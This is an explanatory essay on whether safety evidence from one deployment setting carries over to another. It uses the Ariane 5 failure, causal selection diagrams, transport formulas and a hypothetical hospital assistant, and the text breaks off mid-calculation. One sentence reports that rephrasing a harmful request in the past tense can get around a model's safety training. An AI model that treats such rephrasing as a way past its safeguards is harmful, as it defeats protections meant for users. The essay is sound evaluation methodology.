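# When safety evidence from one deployment setting transfers to another

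## What it means for a safety result to carry over

Safety evaluation means testing a system for harmful failures before people rely on it. Testers choose particular users, tasks, tools and surroundings, and the result describes how the system behaved under those conditions. Developers, regulators and customers often want to apply the result to new settings, such as another hospital, another country or a product with more functions, because repeating every test is slow and expensive. The result does not always hold in the new setting, and one well-documented failure comes from rocketry.

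### Ariane 5 and the software from Ariane 4

The European launcher Ariane 5 made its maiden flight on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement for the main computer. The system's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as that of the one already flying on Ariane 4.

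Part of that software aligns the unit while the rocket stands on the pad, and its results are meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could restart quickly after a late hold in the countdown (a feature they used once, in 1989). Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and didn't need this, but the project kept the function so that the two rockets would share software. During those 40 seconds the software calculated horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 5 the number was too large, so the conversion raised an error and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.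 The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The engineers had considered this kind of error. They identified seven variables whose conversion might fail and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including horizontal bias, because they judged that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This reasoning was sound for Ariane 4, whose early trajectory kept horizontal velocity low enough, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times faster. The specific assumption that failed was that horizontal velocity would stay within the range the software could handle during the first 40 seconds of flight. Successful Ariane 4 flights could not have exposed the problem, however many there were, because they all met this condition.

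More testing of the same sort would not have helped either. According to the Board, the supplier had rigorously tested the unit against environmental factors, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to demand. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. Simulations of the whole flight used a software model instead of the real unit, partly because the project regarded the unit as already fully qualified. A ground test that fed simulated acceleration signals to the real unit would have revealed the fault. The European Space Agency conceded in its summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), that the tests "were not sufficiently representative". The fault was a programming error, but it destroyed Ariane 5 even though the same code had worked on Ariane 4.

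### Source, target and the two kinds of validity

The *source setting* is the set of users, tasks, tools, environment and period in which someone gathered the evidence. The *target setting* is the one they want to make a safety claim about. To *transport* a result is to infer it for the target from evidence from the source. For example, Ariane 4's flights were a source setting and the first flight of Ariane 5 was a target setting.

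Two older terms from research methodology distinguish the ways such an inference can go wrong. *Internal validity* is whether the study correctly measured what happened in the source setting, without some other factor producing the result. *External validity* is whether the result holds in other settings. In its guidance on managing AI risk, the US standards agency NIST describes external validity as whether results generalise beyond the training condition, and advises organisations to document the differences between the measurement setting and the deployment environment.

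Strength in either internal or external validity does not make up for weakness in the other. A randomised trial, which assigns treatments by chance, protects well against errors of internal validity, but its volunteers may differ greatly from the patients who later receive the drug. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) points out that the resulting error can be larger than the error from an unrandomised study of more typical patients. Ariane's rigorous equipment tests had the same weakness.

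Whether a problem is one of internal or external validity depends on the claim. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a limit on how much text an AI agent may process during a test. If the tester wants to know what the model is capable of, a limit that cuts it off halfway makes the measurement wrong, which is a failure of internal validity. If the tester instead wants to know how the model performs under exactly that limit, the measurement is fine, and a problem of external validity arises only when someone applies the result to a product with a higher limit. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says each study should name the population, task, organisational context and AI implementation for which its findings should hold, and state what further evidence would extend them.

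The statistical side of the problem is usually called *distribution shift*, which means that cases in the target differ from those in the source, either in how often each kind occurs or in how a given kind turns out. A smaller version of the problem arises even when the product stays the same. In its 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark (a standard test set) from its accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. Estimating the second requires an inference, and the questions people ask in practice may not be similar at all. A shift can also matter even if it looks small to a human reader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get around a model's safety training.

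### Which number is supposed to carry over

Some measures of a model's performance still hold after a change of setting that makes others inaccurate. Suppose a hospital uses a model that gives each patient message a risk score and flags the message if the score passes a threshold. Out of 1,000 messages, 100 are urgent. The model flags 80 of the urgent messages and 90 of the 900 others.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
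|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of urgent messages that the model flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Specificity | Share of non-urgent messages that it leaves unflagged | 810 of 900, or 90% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alerts that are correct | 80 of 170, or 47% |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Probability that a random urgent message scores above a random non-urgent one; guessing gives 0.5 | At 0.90, the urgent message scores higher in 90 of 100 such pairs |
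| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies | Of 100 messages scored at 20% risk, about 20 prove urgent |

Suppose the same model is used at a second hospital, where only 20 messages in 1,000 are urgent. Nothing else differs, so urgent and non-urgent messages each look just as they did at the first hospital. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same because none of them depends on how large the two groups are. But per 1,000 messages, the model now raises 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, and positive predictive value drops from 47% to 14%.

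Calibration fails as well. At the first hospital, the odds that any message was urgent were 1 to 9, and a score of 20% meant odds of 1 to 4. At the second hospital, the odds for any message are 1 to 49, so the same score now means odds of about 1 to 22, and only about 4 in 100 messages with that score are urgent. A developer who reported only AUROC could truthfully say that performance had carried over, even though nurses found that six in seven alerts were false.

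Many safety results for AI assistants are averages, such as the number of harmful replies per 1,000 conversations. This average can change when the mix of cases changes, even if the assistant still handles each type of case the same way.

### Behaviour depends on the model, the scaffold and the context

Ariane's guidance unit was at least recognisably the same object on both rockets. With AI products it is less clear what the tested object was. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

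B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model itself (the numerical weights that training produces), S is the *scaffold*, meaning the surrounding software that supplies prompts, memory and tools, and C is the context: who uses the system, for what, and under whose oversight. A test holds S and C at particular values. It measures the behaviour of that combination, and evidence about M alone settles the behaviour of a different combination only if S and C make no difference.

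They illustrate this with two imagined clinical products built on one model. A user asks each about a drug interaction. The first product passes the question straight to the model and shows its first answer. The second product's scaffold makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The weights are identical, so no test of the weights can distinguish the products, though a patient with an allergy would be much safer with the second.

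A model's behaviour depends to some degree on the software around it, but it is less clear whether the effects are predictable. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran a small experiment with three models under four scaffolds, which ranged from a plain chatbot to a prompt that told the model to help users check its answers. Two coders rated the 180 transcripts, including on how well the replies supported checking, on a scale from 0 to 2. The checking prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four scaffolds. The exact figures deserve little weight because there were only about fifteen transcripts per combination and the models are no longer current, and helping users check answers is only one part of safety. Still, the difference between the two models is large enough to be a reason not to assume that a safeguard measured on one model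 will work on another.

Context can matter even when the output is identical. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that whether an output causes harm depends on how the system interacts with its environment, so assessing safety means assessing outcomes. A model that occasionally invents a plausible drug dose is harmless in a tool for novelists but could kill someone in a tool that fills in prescriptions. Harm can also depend on who is using the system. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites a study of planning for biological attacks in which participants' expertise was more likely to affect their success than access to a language model.

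Researchers disagree about how far this point extends. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions cannot be answered by examining the model alone. A reply two months later, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product around it. The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, because the reply is mostly about where to intervene. A developer can sensibly train a model to refuse certain requests without assuming that a refusal rate measured in one product will hold in another.

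Safety work in other industries has long started from the context in which a system will be used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers assess a self-driving car for given roads, speed limits and weather, whereas safety work on the most advanced AI models typically looks at concerns beyond any particular application, such as whether a model could evade human control. An evaluation of the second kind still has a source setting, even if nobody has described it.

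### An assistant moves into a hospital

Suppose a developer has tested an assistant in English-language chat with adult users and no tools, so it could only write replies. Reviewers read 1,000 conversations and found a harmful reply in 5. The developer wants to apply this result to a hospital messaging service, where the same model reads patient records and sends messages.

| | Source setting | Target setting |
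|---|---|---|
| Users | Adults writing in English | Patients of all ages and their relatives, some writing in other languages |
| Tasks | General questions | Symptoms, medicines, test results, appointments |
| Tools | None | Reads patient records, sends messages |
| Environment | Test chats that reviewers read in full | A working hospital, where staff check only some messages |
| Period | The weeks of the test | The months or years of service |

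Only M has stayed the same. Some of the changes alter how often familiar failures occur. If medical questions drew most of the harmful replies in the tests, a service that handles almost only medical questions will see more than 5 per 1,000. Other changes create failures that could not have occurred in the tests. For example, the assistant might send one patient's results to another or act on an out-of-date medication list. The figure of 5 in 1,000 is no evidence about how often these failures will occur, because none of the test conversations involved a patient record.

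The tests also shared an unstated condition. Every reply went to the person who had asked for it, and that person could ignore it. Like the low horizontal velocity of Ariane 4, this condition held throughout the source setting but does not hold in the target setting.

### Threats and licences

A cautious developer might respond by warning that the results may not generalise to children, to other languages, or to versions with tools. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) observe in *External Validity* that most writing on the subject likewise lists "threats", meaning explanations of what may go wrong, and rarely states "licensing assumptions", the formal conditions under which a result may be transported.

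They give several reasons why researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". An author who cites threats looks prudent, while one who states an assumption seems to endorse it, and the more explicit the assumption is, the more easily critics can think of ways for it to fail. Threats can also be described in plain English, whereas assumptions require a formal language that can describe what differs between two settings and what stays the same. They use the selection diagram, a causal diagram with extra nodes for the mechanisms that may differ.

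In the hospital example, the developer can do more with a specific assumption than with a general threat. "The results may not generalise to other languages" is a threat that applies to nearly any test, and it gives the developer nothing to act on. "A patient who writes in Spanish is no more likely to receive a harmful reply than one who asks the same thing in English" is an assumption that may well be false, but the developer can check it by translating the test conversations. "The assistant can send messages only to the patient whose record is open" is another assumption, which engineers could make true by building the restriction into the software. Assumptions like these can go into a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context), where a reviewer can challenge them one at a time.

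The Ariane Inquiry Board gave much the same advice. It recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption in the code and its justification documents about the values the equipment would supply, and check each one against the restrictions on the equipment's use. During development, the reasoning for leaving some variables unprotected had not appeared in the source code, and the volume of documentation had hidden it from outside reviewers.

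Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method requires the analyst to already know, at least roughly, where the two settings may differ. The Ariane partners knew this because they had the new trajectory, but they chose to leave it out of the specification. A developer who moves a language model into a hospital will have to find out much of what differs there.

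## Deciding whether a result can be carried over

Pearl and Bareinboim's method determines whether the available evidence is enough to derive the result in the target setting, and gives a formula for the result if it is. The analyst first names the exact quantity the claim is about, then draws a diagram of what causes what, marks every place where the two settings may differ, and finally tests whether the data determine the quantity in the target setting. An algorithm can do the last step. Drawing and marking the diagram depend on what the analyst knows, and most of the disagreement about the method is about those two steps.

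### Naming the quantity

Researchers often don't state the quantity they want to estimate, which statisticians call the *estimand*. "The assistant is safe for hospital use", for example, does not specify one. One possible estimand is the share of patient requests that would get a harmful reply if the assistant answered all of them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the inner workings of AI models and judged that roughly half allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study, and the count depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes", but the gap between claims and evidence is real. If an experimenter alters a model's internal activity and the model then refuses more requests, the experiment supports a claim about refusals under the tested conditions, but not about new jailbreaks (prompts designed to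 get around a model's safety training).

The developer's claim is about how often the assistant would fail if the hospital sent it every message, written P(failure | do(assistant)). This can differ from P(failure | assistant), the probability of failure given that the assistant happened to answer. Suppose nurses choose which messages to pass to the assistant, and they pass on the easy ones. The failure rate among those messages, P(failure | assistant), will be low, partly because of the nurses' choices.

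The *do-operator*, do(x), means setting the variable X to the value x from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. Mathematically, a causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, and do(x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the others unchanged. A randomised trial measures the effects of do(x) directly, because chance, rather than the patients' preferences, decides who gets the treatment. So does a safety test in which the assistant has to answer every request the testers send.

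### Marking the differences

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that sets its value from its direct causes and from influences outside the diagram. A *selection diagram* adds nodes, usually drawn as squares and labelled S. Each S node points to a variable whose mechanism or outside influences may differ between the source and the target.

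The case for carrying a result over rests mostly on the missing S nodes, because leaving one off a variable assumes that that variable's mechanism is the same in both settings. An analyst who knows nothing about the target has to put an S node on every variable, and then the source experiments are no use.

A quantity in the target setting is *transportable* if every model that fits the selection diagram, the source experiments, and the observations from both settings gives it the same value. Finding two such models that give it different values is enough to show that it is not transportable.

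An analyst can decide many cases by checking whether a set of measured variables is *s-admissible*. This means that, once the treatment is set and these variables are known, the S nodes give no further information about the outcome. In the diagram, the variables must block every path from an S node to the outcome after the arrows pointing into the treatment are erased. If the set is s-admissible, two people from different settings who match on these variables have the same chance of the outcome under the same treatment.

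When such a set exists and the treatment does not affect its variables, the target result is an average of the source results for each group, weighted by each group's share of the target. The calculation also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the target also occurred in the source tests. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) applies the same limit to experiments with programmers, whose results extend only over the range of the variable that the experimental sample covered.

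The analyst can ignore some differences between populations. If New Yorkers seek a treatment more often than people in Los Angeles do, for example, the S node points at the treatment. The trial assigned treatment at random, so people's tendency to seek it didn't affect the result.

### Three trips from Los Angeles to New York

Pearl and Bareinboim explain the method with the example of applying results from a randomised trial in Los Angeles to New York. They give formulas without numbers, so the figures below are invented.

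**Age.** The trial measures recovery under a treatment in each age group. Suppose 80% of younger patients recover and 50% of older ones. Los Angeles is 70% younger and 30% older, so 71% recover overall. New York is 40% younger and 60% older. If the cities differ only in age, the S node points at age, and the *transport formula* is

P_NY(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_LA(y | do(x), z) × P_NY(z)

where x is the treatment, y is recovery, z is the age group and Σ_z means adding up over the age groups. The first factor comes from the Los Angeles trial and the second from New York's population figures. The answer is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50%, or 62%. Demographers have made this adjustment for about a century under the name of standardisation. The diagram adds the reason it is legitimate: no S node points at recovery, so the rate within each age group is the same in both cities.

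**Language skill.** Now suppose neither city recorded age, but both recorded language skill. Skill has no effect on who gets treated or who recovers, but it is a proxy for age because older people tend to have more of it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose skill follows age exactly in Los Angeles. The high-skill group is then the older 30%, of whom 50% recover, and 80% of the low-skill group recover. In New York, 60% of people have high skill.

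These numbers are identical to the ones in the age example, and reweighting them gives 62% again. But suppose New York is no older than Los Angeles and its residents simply acquire the skill younger. The S node then points at skill, which has no effect on recovery, and the right formula is

P_NY(y | do(x)) = P_LA(y | do(x))

so 71% of New Yorkers would recover. Reweighting goes wrong because the high-skill group contains different people in the two cities. In New York it is half older and half younger people, who recover at 65% between them, while the high-skill group in Los Angeles recovers at 50%.

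If New York's population is older, and skill varies with age there as it does in Los Angeles, then 62% is right and 71% is wrong. Because nobody measured age, data on treatment, skill and recovery cannot show which explanation is true. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that any distribution of these three variables that fits the language diagram also fits the age diagram, although the two diagrams lead to different formulas. Choosing the right formula therefore requires finding out why New Yorkers have more language skill.

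The proxy worked in the older New York only because skill followed age exactly. If skill followed age less closely, reweighting by skill would correct only part of the difference. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) addresses this harder problem, where the settings differ in a hidden variable and researchers can measure only a proxy for it. Its method relies on data from several source settings.

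**A biomarker.** In the last example the variable lies on the path from treatment to outcome. Suppose a drug helps people recover partly by bringing a blood marker back to normal. Among treated patients in the Los Angeles trial, 90% of those with a normal marker recover, against 40% of the others. The drug normalises the marker in 80% of patients, so 80% recover overall. In New York the drug works less well on the marker: of the New Yorkers who already take it, only half have a normal marker. The S node points at the marker, and the formula is

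P_NY(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_LA(y | do(x), z) × P_NY(z | x)

which gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40%, or 65%. The weights have to come from New Yorkers who take the drug. If 30% of the whole city has a normal marker, then weighting by the city's figures, as in the age example, gives 55%. That is too low because most of those people have never taken the drug.

This formula also assumes that no hidden factor affects both who takes the drug and what happens to their marker. If health-conscious people are likelier to take it and also likelier to have a normal marker, the observed 50% is misleading. Pearl and Bareinboim note that a second randomised experiment in the new population, measuring only the marker, would avoid this problem, though it costs more.

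| What differs | Why it differs | How to use the Los Angeles result | Recovery in Los Angeles | Recovery in New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | New York is older | Reweight by New York's age mix | 71% | 62% |
| Language skill | New Yorkers acquire it younger | Leave it unchanged | 71% | 71% |
| Blood marker | The drug normalises it less often | Reweight by the marker's distribution among New Yorkers who take the drug | 80% | 65% |

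### When there is no formula

Larger diagrams are too complicated to solve by eye, but researchers can analyze them with the *do-calculus*, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) shows that a target quantity written with S in it is transportable if the rules can turn it into an expression where S appears only in terms that have no do-operator.

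A term without S is the same in both settings, so the analyst can take it from the source experiment. A term without a do-operator describes what happens when nobody intervenes, so the analyst can get it by observing the target. A term with both S and a do-operator would require an experiment in the target, which the analyst was trying to avoid.

Pearl and Bareinboim's original procedure for finding these rewritings missed some transportable cases. In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) presented an algorithm that they proved to be complete, meaning that it returns a correct formula whenever one exists. If it returns none, no other analysis of the same diagram and the same kinds of data will find one.

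A result can fail to transfer even when the causal diagram is small. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rural region that wants to adopt a respiratory therapy whose effect was measured in a city hospital network. The recovery mechanism differs between the two places, and an unmeasured factor such as income affects both who gets the therapy and how well they recover. The city's trial result reflects how patients recover in the city, not in the region. Observing patients in the region doesn't reveal the therapy's effect there either, because the treated patients may be richer than the untreated ones.

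A finding that a result can't be carried over applies only to the assumptions and data used. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis, because they allow any variable to change the effect of any other. An analyst who can defend a stronger assumption, such as that two influences add up, may still get a formula for carrying the result over. Data from more sources can also help. Pearl complains that ordinary meta-analysis, which takes weighted averages of studies, is "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". The alternative is to take from each study only the part that holds in the target setting. For example, a developer could combine failure rates from a laboratory test with the mix of requests from a pilot, even though neither would be enough alone.

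### Reweighting the hospital's requests

Suppose the developer who wants to move an assistant into a hospital runs a larger test of 10,000 requests. Of these, 9,000 are routine (appointments, opening hours), and the assistant fails on 9 of them, or 0.1%. The other 1,000 are about medication, and it fails on 20, or 2%. Overall it fails on 29, or 0.29%.

The hospital's message log shows that 60% of its requests are routine and 40% are about medication. If the mix is the only difference, the selection diagram has one S node, which points at the type of request. Type is then s-admissible, as age was in Los Angeles, and the same formula applies:

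0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86%

So the developer should expect 86 failures per 10,000 requests, 80 of them on medication requests. This is about three times the headline figure, although the assistant is no worse at either type of request.

This estimate is less certain than you might expect from a test this large. Medication requests made up only a tenth of the test but account for nearly all of the reweighted failure rate, and their 2% failure rate is based on only 20 failures. Its 95% confidence interval is about 1.3% to 3.1%, which gives a range of 0.6% to 1.3% for the hospital's overall rate. A developer who knew the hospital's mix in advance would have done better to test more medication requests and fewer routine ones.

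A bigger worry is whether "medication request" is a variable like age or like language skill. The risk in these requests may come from the number of medicines the patient takes. Suppose the assistant fails on 1% of questions about a single medicine and 6% of questions about several. In the test, 80% of the medication requests were about a single medicine, which gives the 2% average. If only half of the hospital's medication requests are about a single medicine, the failure rate for medication requests there is 3.5% and the overall rate is 1.46%. The label "medication request" covers different cases in the two places, as with the high-skill group in New York. Reweighting by number of medicines as well would correct this, if that number was recorded.

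The 60/40 mix also needs justification. It comes from messages that patients wrote to nurses, and they may write differently to an assistant that answers at once in the middle of the night. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that what users type to open-ended chatbots depends on the interface, the workflow and the model's own replies, so past conversations do not establish what future ones will contain. The mix is therefore like the biomarker in the New York examples, because the treatment itself changes it. The right weights are those that would occur with the assistant running, and the developer needs a pilot to measure them.

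Researchers have started to use reweighting on AI evaluations. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) applies it to tests in which people rate a chatbot's outputs, for example for safety. Paid online raters tend to be younger and more educated than the general population, and they may skip the most sensitive material. The method corrects for this in two ways. It weights each rating by how common that sort of rater and output is in the target, and it uses a statistical model to predict the ratings the target group would give, with help from a language model instructed to answer as a person of a given age and background. The combined estimate is valid if either correction is good enough. In simulations, its confidence intervals contained the true value under larger differences between the sample and the target than the leading alternatives' intervals did.

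Both corrections still assume what Guerdan and colleagues call "no concept drift", which means that raters with the same recorded characteristics give the same output the same rating, on average, in both settings. For the hospital, the equivalent assumption is that the assistant fails equally often on the same type of request in both settings.

### What a new tool does to the calculation

So far the assistant has only written replies. The developer now gives it a tool that reads patient records and sends messages. This may change how failures happen, so the diagram needs a second S node, pointing at failure. No facts about the request can block a direct path from an S node to the outcome, so type of request is no longer s-admissible.

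The developer can still do the arithmetic, but it would give 0.86% whatever the tool did. Suppose the tool lets the assistant see allergies and current prescriptions, so its failure rate on medication requests drops to 0.5% while the rate on routine requests stays at 0.1%. The hospital's overall rate is then 0.26%. Now suppose instead that the tool doesn't help with medication requests and, in an extra 2% of routine requests, sends one patient's details to another. The routine rate is then 2.1% and the overall rate is 2.06%. Both cases are consistent with the 10,000 tests and the hospital's message log, but their overall rates differ by a factor of about eight. The result is not transportable because the available data can't determine which rate is correct.

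If the tool were already in use in the target setting, the developer could solve the problem by counting its failures there. Before launch, target data can only describe things that exist without the tool, such as the current mix of messages. This is a general difficulty in applying the theory to new products, because its formulas often require observations of the target under the treatment, such as the blood markers of New Yorkers who already take the drug.

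The tool also breaks a more basic assumption of selection diagrams, which is that both settings share one causal diagram. Mechanisms may differ to any degree, but each variable must have the same direct causes in both settings. With the tool, a reply depends on the patient's record, and harm depends on who receives the message. Neither dependence existed in the test, where there were no records and every reply went to the person who had asked.

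Bareinboim and Pearl allow the analyst to repair this by starting from the target's diagram, including its records and recipients, and then adding S nodes in the usual way. (Pearl and Bareinboim warn that harder cases, such as when cause and effect swap places between the settings, need a more elaborate representation.) The repair makes the diagram correct, but it supplies no evidence about the new parts, where the S nodes mark mechanisms that the source tests never exercised.

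Felekis and colleagues, writing in August 2026, relax different requirements of the theory. Their method doesn't need an exact formula or data from the target, but the analyst still needs the shared diagram and has to know which mechanisms shift. The analyst declares how far those mechanisms might move, and the method learns a single map from the source model to the possible targets. It then uses the map's remaining error to compute an interval that contains the true value for every target within the declared distance.

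The guarantee is only as reliable as the declared distance, called the radius. One test used real data on whether tree cover raises the oxygen level in urban streams near Portland, with one creek held out as the target. Choosing the radius by how well the map fitted ordinary observations from that creek gave 0.2. At that radius, the tighter of the method's two intervals missed the true value at all four levels of tree cover, and it covered all four only at a radius of 2 or more. The other interval contained the true value at 0.2 but was fourteen times as wide. The method also works only for linear models, where effects are proportional to their causes and add up. It may well suit stream ecology, but it offers little to a developer whose new tool has added variables missing from the source diagram.

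### The objection that nobody knows the diagram

All of this depends on drawing the diagram correctly, and critics doubt that analysts usually can. Writing about epidemiology, Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019) argue in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* that transporting a result with a selection diagram and a set of background variables requires the analyst to account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the two populations. They think it is sometimes reasonable to assume this has been done when the investigators chose the sample themselves and know exactly how, but usually implausible otherwise. They also knew of no published example with a convincing argument that an effect was transportable only by adjusting for something the treatment had changed, as formulas like the biomarker one do.

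Their best example is a hypothetical trial that finds homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. Suppose someone asks whether this holds in another country, where unmeasured causes of heart disease are more or less common. An analyst using the diagram approach probably has to decline to predict. Most people would say, sensibly, that homeopathy has no effect there either.

The alternative is to carry over the size of the effect rather than the outcome rates. The analyst then has to account only for variables that make the effect larger or smaller (epidemiologists call this effect heterogeneity). Codeine might cause side effects at different rates in Norway and Japan because the two countries have different mixes of variants of CYP2D6, a gene involved in processing drugs. If the drug multiplies the risk by the same factor in Norwegians and Japanese who share a variant, the analyst only has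 to adjust for the variant. For each variant, the analyst multiplies the target country's risk without the drug by that variant's factor, then averages the results over the country's mix of variants. Other causes of the side effects can differ between the countries without biasing the estimate, because the target country's risk without the drug already reflects their effects.

This requires far fewer variables, but the answer depends on how one measures the effect. Suppose a drug raises the risk of a side effect from 2% to 4% in the source setting, and the risk without the drug in the target setting is 10%. If the drug doubles the risk everywhere, the target's risk becomes 20%. If it adds two percentage points everywhere, the target's risk becomes 12%. The source data are consistent with both assumptions. Huitfeldt and colleagues propose choosing a measure based on the probability that treatment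 switches a person's outcome. For a drug that causes harm, they usually end up comparing the shares of people who escape the side effect with and without the drug, which gives a target risk of 11.8% in this case. Their argument works only for yes-or-no outcomes, and it assumes the drug never protects anyone from the side effect it causes in others.

The epidemiologists' approach is also hard to apply to AI products in practice. It requires comparing outcomes with and without the product, and most safety tests don't do that. The 10,000 requests show how often the assistant fails, but not how often the nurses fail without it. To use the approach, the developer would need a separate trial that measured harm with and without the assistant, plus the hospital's current rate of harm from mishandled messages.

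*Variable selection for transportability* (Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues, 2019) takes a middle position, keeping the diagrams but showing that a narrower claim can need fewer variables. In its made-up trial on preventing cognitive decline, blood pressure and a gene variant both affect the outcome and both differ between Finland and the United States. An analyst needs both variables to carry over the risk in each arm of the trial, but only blood pressure to carry over the difference in risk between the arms. To be sure of this, the analyst has to know the form of the equations, which may be harder to defend than the diagram.

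They also simulated analysts who were unsure which variables to include and so included too many. Adding variables that affect the outcome made the estimates more precise, even when those variables were the same in both populations. Adding variables that differed between the populations but had no effect on the outcome made the estimates worse. This is counterintuitive, because visible differences are usually what make people worry. A developer comparing a test with a hospital should therefore first identify what makes the assistant fail, such as the number of medicines in a question, and then check which of those things differ between the two settings.

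Data can replace some of the missing knowledge. *Transportability without Graphs* (Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou, 2025) presents a method for analysts who don't know the diagram, which it takes to be the usual case. The method compares the source experiment with observations from the target and looks for a set of variables that, when held fixed, make the two agree. Agreement suggests both that the effect carries over and that no hidden factor distorts the target observations. If no set passes, the method gives no estimate. It assumes that two errors have not happened to cancel out, and it needs target data on both the treatment and the outcome, so a developer could use it only after a pilot. The paper also gives an example in which adjusting for every available variable would be a mistake, because one variable is s-admissible on its own but not when the analyst adds a second.

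Pearl and Bareinboim answer the general objection by arguing that people make these assumptions anyway. Unmeasured causes and uncertain diagrams trouble every causal analysis, they say, whether or not the analyst represents them formally. Bareinboim and Pearl add that scientists run experiments to use the results elsewhere, which already presumes that the two places have something in common. In the hospital example, the developer relies on an unstated causal diagram whichever rate they quote. Quoting 0.29% assumes that nothing relevant differs, including the mix of requests, while quoting 0.86% assumes that only the mix differs.

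The reply works against people who would rather not state their assumptions. It works less well against Huitfeldt and colleagues, who state theirs and object that the diagram's are too strong to be true. Writing down a false assumption doesn't make the resulting number more accurate, but it lets someone else catch the error. A hospital pharmacist could do nothing with 0.86% alone. If the pharmacist also sees the assumption that "the assistant fails equally often on medication requests in both settings", they can object that the hospital's patients take eight medicines each, and the developer can test that.

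## Bounding the risk when the evidence covers only part of the new setting

A developer who can't calculate the failure rate in a new setting may still be able to put an upper limit on it. Often that is enough, because the hospital may only need to know whether the rate is below, say, 1.5%. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) extends the theory of selection diagrams to this case. A target quantity is *partially transportable* if the source data and the diagram imply an upper limit that the quantity does not exceed in any model that fits both.

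Their method searches for the set of mechanisms that gives the highest error in the target while still reproducing the source data. Mechanisms marked with an S node can take any form in this search. With large samples, the result is the lowest upper limit on the target error that the evidence supports, and more data of the same kind from the same sources will not lower it.

### Two successful sites and a third

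Jalaldoust and colleagues illustrate the problem with three simulated classifiers, programs that predict a yes-or-no label. Ten background variables and a hidden factor determine the label. Another variable, W, indicates the hidden factor and is nearly always right at the two source sites. A further variable, Z, is a consequence of the label and usually has the same value. The background variables and W may behave differently at a new site, but how the label is determined and how Z depends on it stay the same.

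| What the classifier uses | Error at source 1 | Error at source 2 | Error at target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background variables and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Background variables only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The first classifier has the lowest error at both source sites, so a developer who went by test results would choose it. At the target, W carries no information about the hidden factor, and the classifier does about as well as a coin toss. The search for the worst case found a possible target, consistent with all the data and assumptions, where its error is 90%. The error of the classifier that uses only Z never exceeds about 5%.

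Success at two sites therefore does not guarantee success at a third. W worked at both source sites, so the second site gave almost no evidence about places where it doesn't work. A hospital assistant could have the same weakness if it relies on medication lists that both test hospitals update every night but a third hospital updates only once a month.

The worst case isn't always this bad. In another of their examples, a classifier has errors of 11% and 6% at two source sites. Neither figure can be assumed to hold at the target, but the method combines evidence from both sites to show that the error there is at most 18%. It can do this because each source site shares a different mechanism with the target. At one site, the label depends on the input in the same way as at the target, and at the other, the input arises in the same way as at the target.

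These examples are simulations in which the researchers know the true diagram. In practice, an analyst who wrongly leaves out an S node removes the worst cases from the search, so the limit comes out too low.

### Requests that nobody tested

The hospital developer has a more basic problem if the tests and the hospital's messages don't fully overlap. Suppose the 10,000 test requests all concerned adults, but 5% of the hospital's messages concern children. The other 95% have the mix of routine and medication requests that gave a reweighted failure rate of 0.86%. No weight can correct for a group that is missing from the test, but its failure rate has to be somewhere between 0% and 100%:

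Lowest overall rate: 0.95 × 0.86% + 0.05 × 0% = 0.82%

Highest overall rate: 0.95 × 0.86% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.82%

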